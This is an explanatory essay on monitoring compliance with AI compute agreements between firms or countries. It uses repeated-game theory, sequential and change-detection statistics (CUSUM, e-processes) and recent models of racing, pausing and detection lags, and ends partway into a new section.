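Bad-news events, such as whistleblower reports, become more frequent when someone cheats. Suppose false reports arrive at a rate of 0.05 a month under compliance, and reports under cheating arrive at 0.5 a month. If the parties make decisions every day instead of every month, a report is less likely to arrive between decisions in either case, but the ratio of the two probabilities stays at about 10. The loss from false alarms therefore stays about the same, and cooperation remains possible however often the parties can act.

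Good-news events are more frequent when everyone complies, so their absence is the evidence of cheating. Suppose random checks confirm an operator's records twice a month on average if it complies and once every two months if it cheats. A month without a confirmation has a probability of about 14% under compliance and 61% under cheating, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. For a single day, the probabilities are 94% and 98%, and the ratio is only 1.05. That is below the 1.5 needed when c = 1 and g = 0.5, so parties that can change course every day and see each confirmation as it arrives cannot cooperate this way, however patient they are.

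The third kind of signal is a continuous noisy measurement, such as a market price or a power meter reading. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that two firms relying on such a measurement cannot sustain any collusion, even by paying each other, if they can react to it quickly enough and it depends only on their total output. This is true even in one of their examples where anyone who looked at the price could tell at once whether the firms were colluding.

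A short period contains little evidence of cheating. Suppose one party's cheating for a whole month shifts the month's average reading by 1.64 standard deviations. (Test A uses this reading, with its alarm threshold set 1.64 standard deviations from normal.) Cheating for a day shifts the day's average by only 0.3 standard deviations, so the readings look almost the same whether or not someone cheats. A more extreme threshold would raise the likelihood ratio, but it would catch cheating so rarely that even permanent punishment could not deter it. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9 and the best threshold in each case, the agreement is worth 0.994 if the parties make decisions monthly and 0.67 if they make them daily. No cooperation is possible if they decide hourly.

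Judging the monthly average instead of the hourly readings fails as a remedy if the parties can see the readings as they come in. After a run of good readings, a party can cheat because punishment has become unlikely. After a run of bad ones, it has a reason to hold back, but so does the other party, and each would like the other to hold back more. Both therefore cheat more at the beginning, expecting to share the work of repairing the average later. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider this sharing the main reason collusion breaks down.

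Very long periods also hurt cooperation, because a cheater gains more before anyone can respond, so periods of intermediate length work best. Producers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, seem to have learned this in practice. Their cartel first tried to hold a target price but could not tell who was undercutting it. It then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and companies that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. This replaced a continuous shared signal, the market price, with a monthly one that identified the cheater.

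AI operators can change what their chips are doing within minutes, so they satisfy the condition about quick reactions. Whether the result applies to them depends mostly on whether signals can be traced to individual operators. Readings from a meter at a known data centre can be, while the total power use of a region with several operators would be much like a market price. Even separate meters help less if the same disturbances affect them all. Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that when the noise in the two parties' signals is highly correlated, the scope for cooperation remains small.

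### Judging a block by its total

Punishing only after a full set of alarms is extreme. It is more natural to count the alarms in a block and punish if there are too many. Radner (1985) analysed such rules, which he called review strategies, in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*. In his model, an employer sees whether each task succeeds but not how hard the worker tried. The employer pays a constant wage for R periods and then counts the successes. If they fall short of the expected number by more than a margin of error B, a penalty phase of M periods follows, in which both act as they would without a long-term relationship. Then a new review begins.

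The margin has to grow with the block length, R. Random variation in the total grows like the square root of R, so a margin that grows somewhat faster than that lets an honest worker pass almost every time. As long as the margin grows more slowly than R itself, a worker who slacks off throughout will still fail. Radner proved that sufficiently patient parties can get arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome this way, with an arbitrarily small chance of a failed review.

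Suppose a verifier applies test A every week for 100 weeks and punishes if it counts 12 or more alarms. A complying operator triggers 5 alarms on average and fails the review about 0.4% of the time. An operator that cheats in 30 of the weeks fails about 98% of the time, but one that cheats in only 5 fails 4.5% of the time. Like the batches, the count catches sustained violations much more reliably than brief ones.

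An operator that can follow its own alarm count can also adjust its cheating to it. If it has had only one alarm after 90 weeks, it can cheat in all of the last ten and still end with at most 11. If it already has 12 alarms after 60 weeks, it will fail whatever it does, so it has no reason to comply for the remaining 40. Radner noticed both problems and suggested sharing the proceeds of extra successes with a worker who has met the quota, and making the penalty longer the further the worker falls short. For compute, the second suggestion would make the punishment grow with the number of alarms above the limit, so an operator would still have something to lose until the end of the block.

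Keeping the count secret would also remove the opportunity, but the benefit may be small. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compared agreements in which everyone sees the signals with ones in which only a mediator does. They found that if the signals can distinguish one party's cheating from another's, and each party has a limited number of possible actions, secrecy speeds up the approach to full efficiency by at most a factor of about √(−log(1 − δ)), where δ is the discount factor. Leaving constants aside, this is roughly 2 at δ = 0.99 and 3 at δ = 0.9999. Pooling the evidence makes the test more accurate but requires larger punishments, which are harder to arrange as transfers from one party to the other.

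The earlier studies found large gains from withholding information because their signals did not show who had cheated, so every punishment destroyed value. A verifier whose alarms identify which operator cheated has less reason to withhold them, at least if the parties are patient. Prompt alarms also leave more time to respond. Sugaya and Wolitzky caution that when the parties are less patient, secrecy may still help more than their limiting result suggests.

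Testing in fixed blocks also affects the error guarantees a verifier can give. Capitaine and colleagues compare it with continuous testing in a model where an alarm permanently ends cooperation. Their continuous test keeps the probability of ever punishing an innocent party below a chosen limit, however long the agreement lasts, but they prove that it deters only cheaters who deviate in the same way every period. The block test deters any pattern of cheating, and the parties would be willing to carry out its punishments. But it has no such limit on false punishment over the life of the agreement, because each new block adds another chance of a false alarm.

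## Statistical tests and how false alarms add up

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate will flag a complying operator if the verifier runs it often enough. If a monthly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and errors in different months are independent, the chance that a complying operator faces at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

When sensors take readings every few minutes, false alarms add up within a day. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) sets its basic test at a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, then combines the windows to judge a whole run. A day has 288 windows, so judging each one separately would produce about three false alarms a day at one site and nearly 300 at a hundred sites.

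The verifier could demand stronger evidence each time. To keep the chance of any false alarm in five years to 5%, the monthly false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. With the meter used in test A, that means raising the alarm threshold from 1.64 standard deviations to about 3.1, which cuts the detection probability from 50% to 7% a month. A violation would last about 15 months on average before it set off an alarm. Most of this loss comes from judging each month alone. Four consecutive readings of 2.5 standard deviations would together be overwhelming evidence, but the verifier would ignore them all because none reaches the threshold. Statisticians have several ways of pooling such evidence, which offer different guarantees about false alarms.

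### A fixed number of readings

Suppose a meter gives one reading a month. If the operator complies, the readings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A violation raises their average to 1. A reading of x is then e^(x − 0.5) times as probable under violation as under compliance. This factor is the likelihood ratio, which is about 4.5 for a reading of 2 and about 0.6 for a reading of 0.

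In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson showed that, for a fixed set of data, the best test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. This ratio is the probability of the data under violation divided by its probability under compliance. No other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer violations. Each result that the verifier counts as an alarm adds its probability under compliance to the false-alarm rate and its probability under violation to the detection probability. The verifier therefore gets the most detection for a given false-alarm rate by including the results with the highest ratio first.

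The verifier combines several independent readings by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In this example, it needs 13 months of readings to have a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. It should raise an alarm if the readings average more than about 0.65.

The guarantee holds only if the verifier fixes the number of readings in advance and tests the data once. Suppose it instead reran the test every month on all the data so far, and raised an alarm the first time the result was significant at the 1% level. Each test would add another chance of a false alarm, and if the monitoring never ended, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

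### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, designed a test that a verifier can apply after every reading. The verifier multiplies the likelihood ratios from all readings so far and compares the product with two thresholds. It declares a violation if the product reaches the upper threshold, declares compliance if the product falls to the lower one, and otherwise waits for another reading.

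For 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the upper threshold is 0.90/0.01 = 90. Any series of readings that reaches it is at least 90 times as probable under violation as under compliance. Since violators can reach it at most 100% of the time, complying operators can reach it at most about 1.1% of the time, or 1% if violators reach it 90% of the time. The same reasoning gives a lower threshold of 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10.

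Wald's formulas give an average of 7.6 months to a verdict if the operator is violating and 4.4 months if it is complying, compared with 13 months for the fixed test. The product usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it, which makes the real averages a month or two longer and the error rates lower than planned. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average, whether the operator is complying or violating. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* reports that in many cases the sequential test needs, on average, at most half as many readings as a fixed test.

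The time saved depends on the violation being about as large as the verifier expected. If the violation raised the average reading by only 0.5, the product would not tend to rise or fall, and reaching a verdict would take about 15 months on average, longer than the fixed test.

A bigger problem for an AI agreement is that the test assumes the operator either violated from the first reading or never did. A finding of compliance covers only the past, so the verifier has to start a new test, and each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. An operator might also start cheating partway through a test, after months of good readings have already pushed the product down.

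### A violation that could start at any time

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple solution in 1954 for quality control in factories, and statisticians later adapted it to the accounting of nuclear material. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. In the meter example, the verifier adds x − 0.5 each month. Here the violation begins in month 5:

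| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Added to the score | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Because the score resets, an operator can't use a long record of compliance to offset later cheating. The verifier raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection of cheating.

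A test that runs indefinitely needs a different measure of false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the violation starts at an unknown time with no assumed probability distribution. Statisticians therefore usually measure how long the test would run, on average, before a false alarm if the operator always complied. For an average of 50 years (600 months), a threshold of ln 600 (about 6.4) is high enough.

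Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, compare CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest reading. If both are set to give one false alarm in 600 months, the Shewhart chart would take about 38 months on average to catch the violation in the example, and CUSUM about 13. The Shewhart chart is still best for catching a violation in the month it begins, which may be the priority for a short training run.

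### Trading false alarms for delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, laid the basis for a simple formula for the delay. When false alarms are rare,

detection delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / D,

where D is the information per period, meaning the average amount by which a violation raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Its unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the likelihood ratio by e, or about 2.7. The delay is the average for the least favourable start date and earlier readings. As Xie and colleagues explain, no test can do much better by this standard when false alarms are rare, and CUSUM comes close to the limit.

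*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively for a detector of false statements by language models. Each observation adds D nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs ln(mean time) nats before it can raise an alarm. In the meter example, a shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 nats a month, and a shift of two standard deviations adds 2 nats.

| Mean time between false alarms at one site | Delay at 0.5 nats a month | Delay at 2 nats a month |
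|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 2 months |
| 50 years | 13 months | 3 months |
| 500 years | 17 months | 4 months |
| 5,000 years | 22 months | 5.5 months |

A verifier that watches 100 sites and wants one false alarm in 50 years across all of them needs the mean in the last row, 5,000 years between false alarms at each site. Making false alarms at each site 100 times rarer adds only nine months to the delay at 0.5 nats and a little over two months at 2 nats.

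Better sensors help more than looser thresholds, because doubling the information halves the delay. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the agreement with g = 0.5 could survive a lag of nine months when detection was certain, so, roughly speaking, it could tolerate a three-month detection delay but not a 13-month one. The 13-month figure is somewhat pessimistic, because a threshold of ln 600 makes false alarms rarer than one in 600 months. A verifier could reduce the delay to nine or ten months by using simulations to set the threshold more exactly.

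The formula also reverses the ranking of tests A and B. Test B was better when the parties had to respond to each month's alarm separately, because its alarms had the higher likelihood ratio. If the verifier pools the months, those without an alarm also count as evidence, and test A supplies 0.83 nats a month compared with 0.43 for test B. At a rate of one false alarm in 50 years, the delay is about 8 months with test A and 15 with test B. Keeping the meter readings behind test A, instead of reducing each one to "alarm" or "no alarm", would supply 1.35 nats a month and cut the delay to under five months.

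Slow cheating is a particular problem for compute limits. In the meter example, an operator that diverts half as much compute each month shifts the reading by half as much, which cuts the information gained each month to a quarter. Even a test designed for the smaller violation would take about 51 months to catch it, instead of 13. By then the operator would have done twice as much secret computing as it would have done before being caught at the full rate. An operator would therefore rather spread its secret work out, unless the results are worth much less when they arrive late.

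### A limit on false alarms that lasts for ever

A mean time between false alarms is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, notes that a false alarm can still be certain eventually, and that the mean gives little information about when it will come. For example, a test that raised a false alarm in the first month half of the time, and otherwise after 1,200 months, would have a mean of about 600 months.

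An anytime-valid test gives a stronger guarantee. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the verifier watches and whenever it looks. Such tests are easiest to understand as a series of bets, an approach that *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the operator's compliance every month, at odds that are fair if the operator complies. With test A, an alarm multiplies the gambler's money by 0.50/0.05 = 10, and a month without one multiplies it by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.526. If the operator complies, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.526 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average.

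The gambler's money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and that averages at most 1 under compliance, whatever rule decides when to stop. For an e-process M and any level γ between 0 and 1, Ville's inequality states that under compliance

P(M ever reaches 1/γ) ≤ γ.

To see why, set γ at 5% and suppose that the gambler stops on reaching $20. If this happens with probability p, the gambler ends up with at least 20p dollars on average. But no stopping rule can turn fair bets into an average gain, so 20p cannot be more than the $1 the gambler started with, and p is at most 5%.

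A verifier that accuses the operator only when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever accusing a complying operator. Two alarms from test A would reach $20 if the second came by the fourth month, but not if it came in the fifth. If the operator cheats from the start, the money grows by 0.83 nats a month and reaches $20 after about four months.

If the operator complies for years before violating, the gambler loses nearly everything. After five years the money has typically shrunk so much that a violation starting then would take more than three years to detect. One solution is to divide the dollar among all possible start dates, with 1/2 for the first month, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on, and to leave each portion untouched until its month. The total still starts at $1, so the 5% limit still holds. Test A would then detect a violation after about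 4 months if it began at once, 13 or 14 if it began after five years, and 19 if it began after fifty. *E-detectors* (2022) describes this longer delay for later violations as the usual consequence of a permanent limit on false alarms. With the same test, CUSUM set to one false alarm in 50 years takes about eight months to detect a violation, whenever it begins.

The e-detector is a compromise that lets the total allowance for false alarms grow steadily with time. Ramdas shows that an e-detector with a threshold of b months has at most a t/b chance of a false alarm in the first t months. Page's test with a threshold of ln 600 is an e-detector with b = 600, so its chance of a false alarm is at most 10% in the first five years and 20% in the first ten. A verifier that doesn't know how large a violation to expect can average several e-detectors, each designed for a different size, and keep the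 same guarantee.

All these guarantees depend on knowing how the readings behave when the operator complies. If test A's real false-alarm rate at some site were 8% a month instead of 5%, the limit on the chance of ever falsely accusing the operator would rise from 5% to about 12%. If the real rate were above about 22%, a false accusation would be certain. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, give methods for cases where the normal behaviour is only partly known. Persistent errors are harder to handle, because the verifier may count one long disturbance as many independent pieces of evidence. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated than in their simulations, and advise calibrating on that facility's own data.

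### Test-then-Punish

Capitaine and colleagues combine tests of this kind with the threat of punishment in a repeated game. Their players agree to follow a random plan, such as choosing between actions X and Y with equal probability. After each round, everyone sees which actions the others took, but not the probabilities behind them. A player that prefers X might choose it 70% of the time, and no single round would prove it had broken the agreement. The players therefore test whether each player's record fits the plan. If any record fails the test, they all punish permanently, as in a grim trigger.

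The anytime version uses an e-process. Before each round, it estimates the probability of each action from the player's record so far. When the player acts, it multiplies that player's running product by the estimated probability of the action divided by its agreed probability. The N players begin the punishment when any player's product reaches N/γ, which keeps the chance of ever punishing innocent players at γ or less. For two players and γ = 5%, the threshold is 40. If a player chooses X every time, its product after t rounds is 2^t/(t + 1), which passes 40 in the ninth round. A player that chooses X 70% of the time would take about 70 rounds to reach the threshold.

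With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, sufficiently patient players lose at most a fraction γ of the agreed payoff. No player can gain more than ε + γ by switching to different fixed probabilities, where ε is the size of deviation the players will overlook. But the players may have to be extremely patient, because the proof limits the average detection time only to 10 ln(1/γ)/ε² rounds plus a second term that grows even faster as ε shrinks. With γ = 5% and ε = 0.1, the first term alone is about 3,000 rounds. With the payoffs used for tests A and B, the discount factor per round would then have to be at least 0.9997. Real detection times can be much shorter than this limit, as the 70 rounds in the example show.

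This version deters only stationary deviations, which stay the same in every round. One reason is that no test is good at detecting every pattern of cheating. Another is that the test uses the player's whole record. After 1,000 rounds split evenly between X and Y, a player could choose X about 125 times in a row before the product reached 40, compared with nine times at the start. The result is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than the small margin by planning a stationary deviation from the outset. It is not subgame perfect, because players may have reason to deviate later.

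The batch version solves this by testing each batch of rounds separately. After each batch, the players compare how often each of them chose each action with the agreed probabilities, and begin the punishment if the difference is too large. Since earlier batches don't count, a player cannot build up credit, and the threat works against any pattern of deviation. The result is approximately subgame perfect, except after some very unlikely histories. A player can still gain a little by taking the most profitable actions early in a batch, or by deviating too slightly to fail the test.

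If the plan is truly random, a wrongful punishment is certain to happen eventually, but with the batch length in the proof it is too rare to matter much. For two players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, a batch lasts about 1.1 million rounds, and the chance of a wrongful punishment is at most about three in a billion per batch. The batch length is a bigger obstacle, because with five-minute rounds one batch would take more than ten years, and the players would have to value a payoff at the end of it at 99.4% or more of the same payoff today. Shorter batches might work in practice, but the proof does not cover them, and they would make wrongful punishment more frequent.

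The model's most important limitation for AI monitoring is that its players see every action exactly and at once, and only the randomisation is hidden. An AI verifier cannot see the actions themselves. If it could see every job, it would need no statistical test to check a promise to run no undeclared jobs, because that promise involves no randomising. The model fits better where the duty itself is random, such as choosing records for inspection with agreed probabilities.

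Capitaine and colleagues cite anti-doping controls as a practical example of enforcement by statistical testing. The Athlete Biological Passport compares an athlete's biological measurements over time with natural variation, which is closer to an AI verifier's situation than their own model is. Part of their method could still apply to AI verification. If a complying operator sets off test A in 5% of months, with each month independent of the others, a verifier could treat "alarm" and "no alarm" as the two actions and test whether their frequencies fit that rate. Ville's inequality would still limit the chance of false punishment. But the proof that players prefer to comply would have to be redone for signals that only partly reveal what an operator did, and that may arrive months later.

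## Models of AI agreements with delayed detection

The repeated-game theorems leave out the lasting lead a cheater might build and the risk of a disaster that ends the game for everyone. Three economics papers from 2026 allow for such effects. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that find out late that a rival has stopped (*Racing to Ruin*) or sped up (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time a country has to respond to a secret advance during a pause, and how much monitoring it would be willing to pay for. In all three papers, the evidence is accurate once it arrives, so there are no false alarms.

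### Late news that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each develop their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

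At some point, another step is no longer worth the risk to a firm, even if its rival has stopped. If both firms see every step immediately, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see that it has stopped, realise that the only remaining danger comes from its own steps, and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then let the news that one firm has stopped first reach its rival after a random lag, which averages 1/ω when news arrives at rate ω. During the lag, the first firm's profit shrinks as its rival improves, and the disaster can still happen. If the news is slow enough, a firm does better to race for as long as its rival does, so endless racing is an equilibrium. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

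In the numerical example, a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times a firm's current profit per unit of time, stopping at the same moment as the rival is worth 10 times, and stopping alone is worth 0.74 times if the rival never finds out. Endless racing is an equilibrium if the rival takes more than 15 units on average to learn that a firm has stopped. With a shorter lag, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. At a lag of 15 units, the chance that the news reaches the rival before the disaster is only about 6%. A firm would still stop first at those odds, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever.

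Each firm is tempted to let its rival stop first, even with faster news. Each would like to get slightly ahead and stop only when it hears that the other has, so both may race past the point where they should have stopped. But the gain from holding out is small when the lag is short. In the example, the gain is about 7.5 times the average lag, and each firm loses about 7.5 for each unit of time that both keep racing. A firm is therefore willing to hold out for roughly as long as the average lag.

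Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this under conditions on profits and risk late in the race. If news is fast enough, the expected overshoot in every equilibrium is at most on the order of 1/ω. This guarantee is much weaker than the intuition suggests. With the example's numbers, it applies only when the average lag is below about 0.054 units, and at an average lag of 0.01 it limits the expected overshoot to 0.18.

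More transparency can also do harm. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops racing, whatever it learns. Two rational firms could still agree to stop on the same date, but each could also secretly keep racing until it has proof that the other stopped. A firm that does this risks disaster while it waits, so faster news makes waiting more attractive by shortening the period of risk. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops and the proof never arrives.

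The table works this out for the example's numbers and an 8% chance that the rival is rational. Racing forever is worth 1.18 throughout.

| Average lag | Stop now, as a rational rival would | Race until news of a stop arrives | Stop first, so that a rational rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

With a lag of 4, stopping together is an equilibrium, because firms do better by stopping now than by waiting for proof. With a lag of 1, firms do better by waiting, and stopping first is worse than racing forever, so no firm ever stops. With a lag of 0.5, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, because a rational rival would follow soon enough. The damaging outcome, in which no firm stops, occurs at lags between about 0.56 and 2.3.

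Even if observation were instant, firms might not stop racing at this level of trust. With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 30%. The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling those odds would lower it to about 8%.

The news in this model is about restraint, which may be harder to prove than cheating because compute accounting covers only the chips the verifier knows about.

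The results also depend on the assumptions that firms cannot restart and that the danger ends once both have stopped. If firms could restart, the threat of resuming might support an earlier stop, but it could also keep the race going past the point where both would otherwise have stopped. If the danger remained after both had stopped, only the growth of the risk would discourage further development. A high but constant risk would then not stop the race, because the firms would face it either way. A higher level of risk would even prolong the race, since firms that expect a disaster anyway have less to lose.

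### Models hidden until deployment

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change their speed of progress at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Deployed models are harmless until the most advanced one passes the safety frontier, the highest capability that safety research can handle. After that, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Firms pace by advancing at speed g, which keeps deployed models exactly at the safety frontier. A firm whose deployed capability is A, facing a rival with capability B, earns a profit of e^(αA − βB), where α measures the reward for its own progress and β the harm from its rival's.

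Each new model stays hidden from the rival for a lag of L before deployment, during which it earns nothing and endangers nobody. A firm that starts racing therefore has L units of time before the rival can react, and in that time it builds a lead of (1 − g)L. If the rival then races too, the lead stays the same size until the disaster.

Whether a pacing agreement can survive this depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make a race from the safety frontier worth as much as the actual one. Their Proposition 4 has three cases:

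- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no equilibrium sustains pacing, however short the lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least that high but the disaster rate always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium exactly when L is no longer than a threshold L*.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag.

In the low-risk case, both firms would earn more from a joint race than from pacing. A firm that races alone does at least as well as it would in a joint race, because it faces the same risk and a weaker rival. No threat can deter a firm from racing, since the worst its rival can do is race as well.

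At intermediate risk, both firms prefer pacing to a joint race, and each paces until it sees that the other has cheated by racing. The threat to race in response is credible because an extra unit of capability helps a firm more through profit than it hurts it through added risk. But the response comes L units after the cheating starts, and L* is the lag at which cheating and pacing give a firm the same payoff.

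When risk is high, a firm prefers to keep to the agreed pace even if its rival would never respond to a breach. The agreement then holds without the threat of punishment, so a delay in detecting a breach doesn't affect whether firms comply.

The three cases cover every possibility if the disaster rate is constant. If the rate rises as models get further ahead of safety, it can eventually exceed (1 − g)α while the effective hazard is still below that level. The proposition does not establish whether pacing can survive in that situation.

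As an illustration, with numbers that are not Fudenberg and Koh's, take g = 0.5, α = 0.2, β = 0.1, a discount rate r of 0.15 and a constant disaster rate λ. Pacing is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] = 10. Cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−λL))/λ + e^(−λL)/(λ + 0.05),

where the first term covers the time before the rival reacts and the second the race that follows. Setting B(L) equal to 10 gives L*:

| Disaster rate λ | Value of a joint race | Longest lag that pacing survives, L* |
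|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.07 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.09 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | no limit |

At a disaster rate of 0.07, cheating is worth 9.1 if the detection lag is 2 time units and 10.4 if it is 6. A cheater that races alone for 4.7 time units builds a lead that raises its profit by 26% throughout the later race.

The model does not specify how long a unit of time is. If the rates in the example are annual, the agreement survives a lag of up to 4.7 years. If profits and risks changed by the same percentages every month, it would survive a lag of at most 4.7 months.

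Fudenberg and Koh point out that an outside evaluator embedded in each company could shorten the detection lag. This helps directly at intermediate risk, but at low risk even perfect transparency would not make pacing worthwhile. A short lag also does not guarantee that the firms will pace. A joint race is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk, because a firm that slows down alone loses profit without making the world safer.

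The assumption that hidden models earn nothing and endanger nobody looks weak for AI, since a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. It might also keep a forbidden model hidden for longer than usual, but the calculation uses a fixed detection lag. Both would make cheating more attractive than calculated.

### A response window that shrinks

Gan studies a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower. The response window is the time after a secret violation begins during which a response can still undo the violator's advantage. If the follower cheats, Gan takes the window to be the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme.

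The numbers are for a scenario that Gan bases largely on judgments by the AI Futures Project. The follower is six months behind, and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. It needs more than six because it makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. This accounts for 81% of its speed at first, but as the gap closes there is less to learn, and the follower has to rely more on its own research. If its own research moved at a constant speed a, and it picked up a share δ of the remaining gap each month, closing an initial gap G would take ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

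During the pause, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research and keep adding chips. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months and research capacity every 12 months. The later the follower starts a secret programme, the faster that programme runs. After 24 months of full compliance, the follower's catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74. The capability gap stays the same throughout the pause, so monitoring it alone would not reveal this change.

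A detection deadline that works at the start can therefore fail later. If the follower starts cheating in month 12, it catches up 8.61 months later. An inspectorate that discovers the cheating after ten months would meet a one-year deadline, but the leader would already have lost its lead.

### What deterrence costs

To find out whether the countries would agree to enough monitoring, Gan includes the window in a game with four payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. If one breaks out while its rival keeps waiting, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. The payoffs combine the value of survival, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. For example, the 2.5 for mutual compliance is a 90% chance of surviving with an outcome worth 3, minus a cost of 0.2.

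Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month while a country is cheating. If a finding arrives within the window of w months, the rival restarts its programme and both end up with the racing payoff of 1.0. The restart is credible because 1.0 is more than the 0.6 from waiting. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

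Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

This is the deterrence bound. Halving the window doubles the monitoring that the countries need.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while cooperation raises it by 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 compared with a race. Neither country will accept monitoring that outweighs this gain, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month (the participation bound). Both bounds can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

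| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation must be worth at least 1.0, the payoff from racing. The agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the window reaches the critical length of 6.89 months. By month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 1.80, more than the 1.5 gain it would protect.

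Fairly weak monitoring is enough to deter cheating here. At the start of the pause, it has only a 32% chance of detecting a secret programme in time, and a finding takes about 31 months on average. A cheater gains only 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) but loses 1.5 if the rival catches it, so a 68% chance of the gain and a 32% chance of the loss roughly cancel out.

But a country that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It might try because it valued a lead more than its rival had assumed, or because a new government had different priorities. Deterrence depends on the other side's calculation, so it gives little protection when that calculation changes. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, at a cost of 5.2 per country, more than three times what cooperation gains them. Even at the start, the most monitoring they would pay for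 would detect only 49% of breakouts in time.

Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement a lot, and a slow response shortens it:

| Monitoring cost | Restart at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (13.5m) | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| Baseline (27m) | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
| Double (54m) | never | never | never |

At the baseline cost, each month the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. Preparing in advance for a restart could therefore help as much as better sensors. The month 31.8 figure is the end of the game's range, because after that the 36-month pause would expire before a cheater could catch up. Gan also considers a promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which each could verify. In the example, this makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable,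 and moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The baseline dates all fall well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

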